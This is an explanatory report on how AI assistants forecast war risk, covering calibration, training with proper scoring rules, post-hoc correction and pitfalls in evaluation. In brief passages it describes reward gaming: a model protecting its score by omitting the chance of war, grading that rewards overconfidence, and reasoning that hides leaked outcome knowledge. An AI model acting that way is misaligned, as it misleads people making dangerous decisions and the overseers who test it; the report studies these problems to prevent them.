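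Even a caveat might not be enough. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton, a business school, which found that people relied on a language model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. Organisations therefore need checks that don't depend on the reader noticing a caveat. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no joint guidelines for catching AI targeting mistakes.

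The cost-loss rule also supports checking first. Even if the report had been 90% likely to be right, one in ten such boardings would have been of a ship without nuclear components. Rechecking the evidence took little effort compared with the harm such a mistake could do. When an action is dangerous and hard to reverse, an assistant should tell the user both how likely the claim is to be true and what could be checked before acting.

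### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of war can affect the outcome by changing what governments do. Suppose two countries have a 30% chance of war if nobody intervenes, and a public forecast of 30% prompts mediation that halves the risk. Because the warning works, war follows only 15% of such forecasts, and the forecaster looks alarmist.

If people react predictably, the forecaster can look for a number that remains correct after publication. Let x be the published probability, and suppose that every 10 points in it prompt enough mediation to reduce the risk by 5 points. The actual chance of war is

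30% − 0.5 × x

If publishing a 20% forecast would make mediation just likely enough to bring the actual chance of war to 20%, the forecast would be calibrated. In practice, nobody knows how people will react to a forecast that precisely. It is more useful for the assistant to give two conditional forecasts, such as "about 30% if nobody mediates and 15% if someone does". Unlike the single figure, these also show an official how much mediation would lower the risk.

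A forecast can also make itself true by causing panic. Imagine a bank near the border that has a 2% chance of closing if its customers stay calm and an 80% chance if they rush to withdraw their money. If a forecast of 2% keeps them calm and a forecast of 80% starts the rush, both forecasts are calibrated, so the forecaster can't use calibration to choose between them. Choosing 2% because it does less harm is still honest, since 2% is accurate once customers have heard it. But it would be a lie if the rush had already begun, because the chance of closing would then be 80%.

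Warnings of war can hurt an economy even when they are right. In January 2022 the US government was warning publicly that Russia might soon invade Ukraine, and President Zelensky complained that such warnings were causing panic and economic damage. Russia invaded on 24 February. That August, Zelensky told *The Washington Post* that warning the population openly would have cost Ukraine 7 billion dollars a month. He gave that estimate in defence of his own decision, and it doesn't count the people who might have left in time. The US warnings also didn't prevent the war, though nobody can know what would have happened without them.

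An AI assistant's private answer to one resident has almost no effect on events, but millions of people may ask the same model. If they asked many independent advisers, some would hear a figure that was too high and others one that was too low. If one model's estimate is 3% when the true danger is 1%, every resident who would leave at 2% has a reason to leave on the same day, and the crowded roads make it harder for those in real danger to leave. If the estimate is 1% when the danger is 5%, those residents all stay. An average accuracy score wouldn't distinguish these shared errors from scattered ones.

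So far this concern is based on argument rather than observed cases. The date Grok gave for the attack on Iran spread widely only after the attack. Harford is also uneasy about highly accurate forecasts from systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies, because predictions are often attempts to shape the future. Developers therefore have reason to monitor how many people receive the same forecast and what they do with it. But these concerns don't justify withholding a probability from one person deciding whether to leave, who would bear the consequences of not knowing.

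### Betting on war

The bettor in the table buys a contract only if war is more likely than its price implies. An assistant that puts the chance at 5% when the market price implies 8% should first doubt its own estimate, since no entry in Dominus's analysis of ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price. If the assistant moves its estimate towards the price, it should give the resident and the traveller the revised estimate too. It should also tell the bettor that the market's resolution criteria may differ from the definition of war behind the assistant's estimate.

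People object to bets on wars and crises because they let someone profit from deaths. In 2003 the US Defense Department cancelled a planned market on political events in the Middle East after two senators attacked it as betting on terrorism. A practical objection is that the bets give people who can influence an event, or news about it, a reason to do so. Supporters answer that market prices reflect information that could help people avoid harm. A developer could reasonably have its assistant decline to help place such bets, but giving the bettor a false probability would mislead anyone else who saw it.

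If users bet on an assistant's estimate, they move the market price, and the assistant may later mistake that price for independent confirmation. An assistant can reduce this problem by saying how much of its estimate comes from the market, so that a user who checks the price afterwards doesn't count it as a second opinion.

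## Training a model to state its uncertainty accurately

A resident who leaves town because a model gives a 5% chance of fighting is trusting that fighting follows about one in twenty such forecasts. Ordinary training does little to make forecasts this accurate, and parts of it make them less so. Several research groups have made models' percentages more accurate by changing what training rewards, though mostly on subjects other than war.

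### Why ordinary training discourages percentages

Reward models, which learn to predict people's ratings of answers, tend to give confident answers higher scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found this bias by adding confidence scores to the answers being rated. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) suggests that, in wording, the bias is mainly against hedges. Its reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and emphatic statements 0.82, and it scored hedged statements lowest. Human raters also marked hedges down but showed no preference for emphatic statements. An assistant trained on such ratings would tend to write "There won't be a war" instead of "There probably won't be a war".

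Right-or-wrong grading has a similar effect. Suppose a model puts the chance of war by 30 June at 10%, and a correct answer earns one point. Answering "no" would earn it 0.9 points on average. Answering "about 10%" would earn the same if the grader reads it as "no", and nothing if the grader treats it as a failure to answer. Giving the percentage can therefore lower the model's score but never raise it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under such grading, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

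They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). A model whose answer has a probability c of being right can then expect

c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. This makes it worthwhile to admit ignorance, but the model still has to choose between a flat answer and none. Neither helps a resident who would leave at 2%.

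### Why a Brier reward favours the forecaster's real estimate

A developer can instead ask for a probability and use the Brier score as a penalty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of war is b but states p. The squared error will be (1 − p)² if war comes and p² if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = p² − 2bp + b = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The last term doesn't depend on the stated number p, and (p − b)² is zero only when p equals the forecaster's belief b. A forecaster who believes 10% can expect a penalty of 0.09 for stating 10%, 0.10 for stating 0% and 0.25 for stating 50%.

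The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is also proper. It is much more sensitive to errors about rare events than the Brier score is. Stating 0.1% when the chance is 1% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008, about 120 times less than stating 60% when the chance is 50%. The same two errors worsen the expected logarithmic score by 0.014 and 0.020. A developer who wants a model to distinguish a 1% chance of nuclear attack from a 0.1% chance therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. However, a forecast of 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, so developers have to limit how extreme the forecasts can be.

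### Training on questions with known answers

Most work on training models to state their uncertainty has used questions whose answers people already know. In an early experiment, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. If the model solved 30% of one type of problem, they trained it to state 30% confidence on every problem of that type. The target was in effect a base rate, with the type of problem as the reference class.

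Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Their model wrote out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q, and received

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence gets −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence gets −0.01. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states exactly that, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its real confidence in it.

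The reward for being correct is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an absurd answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score would bring the problem back, even with the reward for being correct. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn zero. A forecast of a specified war avoids this problem because the model can't choose the event. But in an open-ended reply about a crisis, a model could protect its score by predicting that tensions will continue and leaving out the chance of war.

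Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The error was 0.37 after ordinary right-or-wrong training and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). The benefit carried over to six other sets of questions on new subjects, where the error was 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward, though an average gap of 21 percentage points is still large.

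The reward had a larger effect than the instructions. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

ConfTuner, a method that Li, Xiong and colleagues published in 2025, uses the Brier score to train a model without reinforcement learning. Before a model writes a confidence figure, it assigns a probability to each figure it could write. ConfTuner's penalty is the average squared error of those figures, weighted by their probabilities, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. If the model has a 70% chance of writing "90%" and a 30% chance of writing "50%", and its answer is wrong, the penalty is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642. The researchers proved that this penalty is also a proper scoring rule.

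*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which samples several answers from a model, adds hedges that match how well the answers agree, and trains the model on the hedged text. The method doesn't require known correct answers. It brings the model's wording closer to its own certainty, but it can't correct a model that is consistently wrong. For forecasts, developers would have to sample percentages rather than yes-or-no answers, because a model that puts the chance of war at 10% may answer "no" every time and so learn to leave out the hedge.

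### When a model never tries the right number

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, and gave most of their wrong answers with high confidence.

Wang and colleagues show that training adjusts each confidence number in proportion to how often the model already writes it, so rare numbers hardly change. When they trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, its calibration improved but its discrimination did not. The model had only shifted between the few numbers it already wrote often. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

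To fix this, they add a stage of training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 80% for the right ones and 30% for the wrong ones. They then pick equal numbers of answers for each target value, so that the model practises the whole range. Adding this stage cut calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general reasoning.

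A model that habitually gives crises a 20 or 30% chance of war might never answer 3% during training, and rewards could not then teach it to. To correct this, developers could train it on target probabilities taken from base rates or the estimates of skilled human forecasters, since nobody can run the same crisis 50 times and count the wars.

### Training on events that have since resolved

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model on 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions about real events from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while it was open and gave the model the question with headlines from before that date. The model's reward was the negative of its Brier score. They presented the questions in chronological order and used each only once, because a second pass would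 have let the model memorise the outcomes.

The best version also trained on 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts. The researchers tested it on 1,265 later questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

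Training made a fairly small model more accurate than o1, then one of the strongest available, but the market was still well ahead.

Some of the same researchers then trained a model on 5,120 questions, all generated from news articles (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026, *Future-as-Label*). They scored its forecasts with the logarithmic score and limited them to between 0.1% and 99.9%. On 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and reduced its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved its Brier score only to 0.239.

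The gains did not carry over to every platform. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) later tested the trained model on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. It scored 0.258, worse than the original model's 0.238, and its calibration error was also higher. A good record on one platform's questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's percentages will be accurate elsewhere.

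In both Turtel studies, the model was given its evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead let a model search the web during training, with filters to keep out later news. They used 2,113 Polymarket questions, 40% of them about politics. Training cut the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, and its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. Although the trained model was better calibrated, it was still no more accurate than someone who answered 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25. The test was hard because the researchers had chosen questions that traders considered undecided and had hidden the market price from the models.

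One of their published transcripts shows how a forecast can score well despite poor reasoning. The question, with a cutoff of 11 June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June. The trained model's searches found old material, and the filter blocked two of the pages it tried to open. By its fifth step, its notes covered Trump's withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and the 2024 election campaign, but not the war that had begun in February. It gave a 20% chance, no meeting took place, and the forecast earned a good Brier score of 0.04. This was a test, but in training the same result would have reinforced research that missed the war. Such luck averages out only over a large number of questions.

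In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to search, and had it forecast each event on several dates. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. On Brier's original, larger scale, the trained model scored 0.626, compared with 0.731 before training and 0.668 for a version that was given each event on only one date. Using several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome, when a user would have the most time to act.

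To find out what had improved, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the model found before and after training and gave both sets to the same forecasting models. The articles found after training improved scores by 0.011 to 0.016. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately, and less came from finding better evidence.

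### How a training shortcut pushes forecasts towards 0%

A model trained with a proper score can still become overconfident if the training method distorts the score. Most of these studies used versions of GRPO, a training method in which the model makes several forecasts for the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward, then makes the above-average forecasts more likely. The standard version also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that every question has a similar influence on training.

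Suppose the true chance of war is 10% and the model tries forecasts of 8% and 12%. If there is no war, the 8% forecast scores 0.008 higher. If there is a war, the 12% forecast scores 0.072 higher, nine times as much. Peace is nine times as common as war, so the two effects cancel out and the model stays near 10%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences equal in size. Training then lowers the forecast nine times for every time it raises it by the same amount, so the model's forecasts fall. By Ye and colleagues' formula, they would move toward about 1%.

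In a 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of the forecasts from a model trained with the standard method and no safeguards were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 100%. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme, although some answers then contained gibberish. Ye and colleagues found that the division made the model's probabilities worse but left the accuracy of its top choice about the same, so a developer who tracked only right and wrong answers wouldn't notice the problem.

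### Rewarding text that readers can use

These methods reward the accuracy of a stated number, although users usually read whole paragraphs. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band, Li and colleagues instead rewarded a model for writing text that helped a reader make accurate forecasts. They first trained the model to include statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance". A second model then stood in for the reader and used the text to answer related questions with probabilities. A proper scoring rule compared those probabilities with the correct answers, and the score determined the writing model's reward.

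For a war, a developer could have the model write a paragraph about a past crisis using only the news available then. The reader would see the paragraph and a question such as "Will fighting between the two armies kill at least 25 people by 30 June?" Suppose the true chance is 7%. The reader's forecasts in this table are invented.

| Main sentence of the paragraph | Reader's forecast | Expected squared error |
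|---|---|---|
| "Tensions are high and war is possible." | 40% | 0.174 |
| "War is unlikely." | 20% | 0.082 |
| "I put the chance of fighting that kills at least 25 people by 30 June at about 7%." | 7% | 0.065 |

The reward applies to the whole paragraph, so it also discourages a long account of troop movements that leads the reader to raise a 7% estimate to 15%. The developer could add questions about whether the border will close or a neighbour will join the fighting, so that the model learns to cover what people nearby need to know.

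The weakness of this method is that the simulated reader may interpret words differently from people. In Petridis and colleagues' comparison, models assigned "possible" a higher probability than people did. A model trained with such a reader might therefore use "possible" for an even chance, leaving human users with too low an estimate. Developers could reduce this risk by fitting the simulated reader to forecasts that people made after reading similar texts.

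Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to state its uncertainty accurately. They found that readers, including people, could make better-calibrated judgments from its text than from that of models trained only for factual accuracy. Their tests covered trivia, science, medicine and biographies, and show that the method can work for facts, but did not include forecasts.

### Correcting forecasts after training

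Developers can also leave the model alone and correct its numbers afterwards. The usual method, Platt scaling, works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p):

corrected log-odds = A × original log-odds + B

The developer chooses the A and B that best fit the outcomes of past forecasts. An A below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and an A above 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%. B raises or lowers them all. If A is 0.7 and B is 0, a 90% forecast becomes 82% and a 5% forecast becomes 11%.

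Metaculus tried this on forecasts from its bot tournaments in the first two quarters of 2025. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Both gains were statistically significant.

Platt scaling with a positive A keeps forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. It may also fail on a new kind of question. Dai and colleagues found that Platt scaling cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.104 to 0.034 on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. When they corrected another model, Qwen3-32B, and tested it on Kalshi questions, its error rose from 0.097 to 0.148. Their version multiplied the probability, rather than the log-odds, by A, which handles very small probabilities poorly, so the usual formula might have done better.

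A correction fitted to ordinary questions can make forecasts of war inaccurate. If it multiplies the log-odds by A = 0.7, an accurate 1% chance of fighting becomes 3.9%, and a resident who should leave only if the chance is above 2% would leave without good reason.

Some developers also cap forecasts, for example by replacing anything below 2% with 2%. In Metaculus's survey of its autumn 2025 tournament, 47% of developers with top-15 bots used caps, compared with 29% in the bottom half of the prize winners. Among the winners, capping correlated with score at 0.48 (p = 0.005). Caps limit the damage when a bot misreads a question or mistakes an open question for a settled one, but they make forecasts of rare events useless. In the sample reply, the chance of fighting starting on any one day was about one in 2,500. If each day had a 1% floor, the chances for the 181 days would add up to at least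 181%.

Dai and colleagues' own correction, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, takes the question's subject into account. A small language model reads the question and another model's forecast, then produces a curve showing how plausible each probability is. The curve's average is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is, much as analytic confidence does. The calibrator learns from outcomes and the spread of human forecasts, because a single outcome can't show how wide the curve should be.

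The calibrator lowered the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.146 to 0.125, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.129. The calibrator also slightly improved discrimination, and it reduced calibration error on the Kalshi questions where Platt scaling had increased it. Forecasting errors tended to be larger when the curves were wider, but the models' stated confidence in their forecasts was a poor guide to error.

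The calibrator also did better than two models trained specifically to forecast, which suggests that developers may not need to retrain large models. But the comparison was uneven because the calibrator had learned from the same two platforms that supplied the main test questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) calls for a comparison of the two approaches with the same data, model and computing budget.

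### What is different about war

None of these gains was measured on war alone. Damani et al. and Wang et al. used maths, reasoning and factual questions. The studies of real events are more relevant, but their main scores combine political questions with many other subjects. The closest evidence comes from Nemkova and Indukuri, who tested an older model on escalation in five conflicts. A statistical correction improved its Brier score, but only to the level achieved by predicting the base rate. Training might reach the same limit, partly because war is rare.

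Suppose a model forecasts the chance of war for 1,000 pairs of rival states, and ten pairs go to war. A model that always answers 1% is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.0099, where lower is better. A better model gives 8% to 100 tense pairs, eight of which go to war, and 0.2% to the other 900, two of which do. Its forecasts would be far more useful to people living near a border, but it scores 0.0094, so a reward based on the Brier score would be almost the same for both models.

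Luck can erase even that small advantage. If only four of the 100 tense cases had ended in war, the model that always answered 1% would have scored slightly better. If the true chance of war is 8% in each case, four or fewer wars would occur about one time in eleven. A developer who trained on such a record would teach the model to ignore the warning signs.

The logarithmic score rewards the better model more clearly, but it doesn't increase the number of wars in the training data. Developers can add past wars, but this can push the model's forecasts above the real base rate. If half of the training cases end in war, a model calibrated on them will give war an average probability of 50%. To restore a real base rate of 1%, the developer would have to divide the model's odds by 99, which turns a forecast of 90% into about 8%. Platt scaling can do this with a B of −4.6, but only if the developer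 knows the real base rate.

Prediction-market questions can mislead a model in the same way. People write questions about events that seem likely enough to discuss, and Afifi and colleagues kept only questions with a market price between 10 and 90%. A model trained on these questions gets little practice estimating the much smaller chance of conflict between most pairs of states.

Lowering the death threshold for including a conflict gives a model more cases to learn from. Forecasting the same crisis on several dates also gives it more practice, but those forecasts share one outcome. Similarly, if a war closes an airport, raises oil prices and empties an embassy, questions about all three may resolve "yes" together. A model trained on them could overgeneralize from that one war. A developer can limit this by giving each question less weight when many come from the same conflict.

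The wait for outcomes limits training on current events. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained a model on live questions for eight consecutive days, using the Brier score as a penalty, and the model's accuracy on 500 test questions generally improved. This approach can teach a model about next week's events, but the developer may replace the model before learning whether a forecast of war within six months was right. Developers can score forecasts about past crises immediately, but these are useful only if the model hasn't already learned how the crises ended.

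## Testing whether the stated uncertainty is accurate

Most of the training studies scored a percentage that the model gave on request, but someone who asks an assistant whether war is coming may get several paragraphs, sometimes without a number. A developer can test such replies by collecting questions that nobody can answer yet, saving what the assistant writes, converting the wording into probabilities, and scoring those once the outcomes are known. Each step can make the assistant look better or worse than it is.

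### Scoring a free-text answer

The choice of questions can largely determine the score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes 40 ForecastBench questions about political violence and protest. Twenty asked whether the number of events in a country would rise above its recent average, and the other 20 asked about a tenfold rise, for example in deaths in Finland. None of the tenfold rises happened. An assistant that knew nothing about the countries could have answered 0% to the tenfold questions and 50% to the rest, and received a respectable-looking Brier score of 0.125.

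Questions written after the event tend to lean towards "yes", because news reports mostly cover things that happened. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) add in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that some are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on one block of a Detroit street. In their study of the 2026 war with Iran, Li and colleagues chose 11 turning points after the fact, partly by asking five people in the Middle East which moments they remembered best. That suits a study of how models reason in a crisis, but it leaves out quiet days, when a model might have raised a false alarm. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the countries and dates in advance.

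Testers should type each question as a user would, in several fresh conversations, and save each whole reply with the date, model version and search results. They should ask for a percentage in a separate conversation, because adding "answer with a percentage" to the question would change the reply they are trying to test.

Some replies will contain no forecast. If the testers drop them, an assistant can improve its score by answering only easy questions. According to Dominus, ForecastBench enters 50% for a missing forecast. This is harsh when the event is rare. If war has a 2% chance, answering 50% scores 0.25, while answering 2% scores about 0.02 on average. Entering the base rate and reporting the number of refusals separately would be fairer.

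Converting words into probabilities is harder, because readers disagree about what the words mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research that found people also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is more severe, and as a lower one when it is rarer. War is both severe and rare, so a conversion table based on other subjects may not fit it. Testers can instead show people the assistant's reply and ask what chance of war it conveys.

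Averaging those readings before scoring hides the disagreement. For any group of readers,

average of the readers' scores = score of their average reading + variance of their readings

In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, readers' interpretations of "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. The variance is 0.21², or 0.044, so scoring each reader's interpretation separately would give an average score 0.044 worse than scoring their average interpretation. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) keeps some of this spread by giving each hedge a range of values instead of one number, based on up to 180 ratings.

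Hiring people to interpret the replies is expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) trained a small model to do this and checked it against people's ratings. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) asked ten models and 94 people what probability a speaker had in mind in sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". Seven of the models matched the typical human reading better than the average person did.

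However, the models' own beliefs affected how they read the speaker's uncertainty. The six best models gave the same phrase a probability 7 points lower on average when the statement was false than when it was true. People showed a much smaller difference. The models date from 2024 and the statements were trivia, but the same bias could distort a test of war forecasts. A judge model that gives war a low probability may read "war is likely" as weaker than the assistant meant. If the judge's training data include the outcome, its readings may shift towards the right answer and make the assistant look more accurate than it is. The testers should therefore have the judge read replies before the outcome is known, and compare a sample of its readings with those of human readers.

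Agreement among a judge's repeated readings is weak evidence that the readings are accurate. Petridis and colleagues found that asking models to explain their readings made each model more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models.

Testers can also record the wrong outcome. Paleka, Goel and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for questions whose outcomes an AI search tool determined. Suppose war breaks out in 2% of the cases tested and the testers misrecord 2% of outcomes. They will record war in about 3.9% of cases (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.02), and a perfectly calibrated assistant will seem to have estimated the risk at about half its true level.

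Testers can find the source of an error by scoring both the percentages the assistant gave when asked and the percentages readers inferred from its prose. If the assistant's percentages score well and the readers' score badly, the assistant's estimates were sound but its wording misled readers.

### Calibration curves and scores

A calibration curve plots how often events happened against the probability the forecaster gave them. Here is an invented record of 200 answers about conflict.

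| Stated probability | Answers | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 70% | 10 | 4 | 40% |

A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal, where the two percentages are equal. The 70% answers fall far below it, but there are only ten of them. Even if 70% were the right probability for each, four or fewer of the ten events would happen about 5% of the time.

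The table is enough to calculate the Brier score's penalty for poor calibration, its credit for discrimination and its base-rate term, in that order:

Brier score = Σ (n/N)(p − f)² − Σ (n/N)(f − b)² + b(1 − b)

The sums run over the rows of the table. In each row, n is the number of answers, p the stated probability and f the share of events that happened. N is the total number of answers, and b is the base rate, here 18 of 200, or 9%. The last term is the score for stating the base rate every time. For this record the terms give

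0.0046 − 0.0091 + 0.0819 = 0.0774

The assistant's score is 0.0045 better than it would get by always answering with the base rate. Almost all of its calibration penalty comes from the ten answers of 70%, and changing those to 40% would roughly double its advantage.

In a study of prediction-market questions, Li and colleagues report the same split for Claude Opus on events after mid-2025: 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. Perfect calibration would have lowered the score only to 0.181, so any large improvement would have to come from better discrimination.

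Their results also show why testers should distrust scores for categories with few questions. Across about 1,500 questions, the scores of Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.6 differed by only 0.009. On the 34 questions about geopolitics, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, but five confident misses would be enough to produce that gap.

Calibration alone can favour the less useful forecaster. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 becomes pope. Another gives five front-runners 10% each and the other 95 about 0.5% each. If a front-runner wins, one of the five 10% forecasts has come true, a rate of 20%, so the second forecaster looks worse calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

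The logarithmic score separates the two forecasters more clearly, giving the first an average penalty of 0.056 and the second 0.032. To avoid infinite penalties, *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. This caps the penalty at 6.9, but forecasts of 0.1% and 0.001% then get the same penalty if war breaks out.

Testers should report scores for rare events separately from scores for events with more even odds. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. Perfect forecasts on the 5% questions would improve the overall Brier score by 0.024, less than half the 0.05 gained by improving the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15.

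### Why rare events need so many questions

If an assistant says 5% when the true chance of war is 2%, its expected Brier score worsens by only (0.05 − 0.02)², or 0.0009. But someone who plans to leave home if the risk reaches 3% would leave because of that error.

Detecting the error takes a large sample. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of condemning a calibrated forecaster and want an 80% chance of catching a real error. The number of questions they need is about

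[(1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / (0.05 − 0.02)]² ≈ 330

Distinguishing a true rate of 5% from one of 2% takes about 330 questions, using z-values of 1.96 for a two-sided 5% significance level and 0.84 for 80% power. Among those questions, we would expect about 16 wars if the true rate were 5% and about seven if it were 2%. Distinguishing 50% from 20%, which is the same ratio, takes only about 20 questions.

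The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, but the outcomes of war questions are often correlated. If testers ask m questions about each crisis and the outcomes within a crisis have a correlation of r, they need 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many questions. With ten questions per crisis and a correlation of 0.3, they need about 1,220 questions instead of 330, covering 122 crises.

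Nemkova and Indukuri had 310 test cases, 62 from each of five countries. If cases from the same country had a correlation of just 0.05, the set would carry about as much information as 77 independent cases. The 0.05 is a guess, but it shows that even a weak correlation can make a large test much less informative.

Testing on linked questions can also favor overconfidence. If ten questions all depend on whether one war starts, and the chance of war is 30%, an honest forecaster answers 30% to all ten. An overconfident forecaster who answers 0% has a worse expected score, 0.30 against 0.21, but beats the honest one 70% of the time. If testers compare many assistants during a single crisis, the winner may have been overconfident and lucky. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

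Escalation in an existing conflict is more common than a new war, so testers have more events to count. They should still compare dangerous and quiet periods within the same country. In Nemkova's 22-country test, models mostly distinguished violent countries from peaceful ones. Pooling results across countries can make this look like an ability to predict when violence will rise.

### Leakage

Waiting for enough outcomes could take years, so researchers often ask models to forecast past events as if from an earlier date. The danger is that information about the outcome reaches the model, a problem called leakage.

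Sometimes a question's deadline reveals its answer. Paleka and colleagues cite "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", from a set of questions that had all resolved by January 2024. This question could have resolved so early only if the war had begun. At least 3.8% of the questions in the set had resolved early in this way.

Search engines can also leak information about later events, even when they filter pages by date. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned an article about the Electoral College, although the date had little connection with American elections until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for a border town could likewise favour old articles that became important only after an invasion.

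Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work reliably. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions, some of which had resolved before the models' training data ended. The models did much better on those, although people had found the earlier and later questions about equally hard (Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243). Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap overall, but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that heavy news coverage makes knowledge of such events harder to suppress.

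The later questions were probably not simply harder. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to January 2025, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions new to both models, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't a dependable check either. Reasoning models rarely mentioned later events in their explanations, yet they had a larger remaining gap than other models. In one example, Gemini gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 and supported it with historical rates. A careful forecaster could have said the same in 2023, so a reader can't tell from the explanation whether the model remembered the outcome.

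Even a partial memory of what happened can inflate a model's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes leakage as a pull towards the outcome, away from the forecast the model would have made without knowing it. If a model would have given a war a 30% chance without that knowledge, and the war happened, its squared error would be 0.49. A memory that pulls the forecast halfway to 100% makes it 65% and cuts the error to 0.12, so the model gets three quarters of the benefit of knowing the outcome. According to the paper, leakage helps most with events that surprised people and then received heavy coverage, as many wars do.

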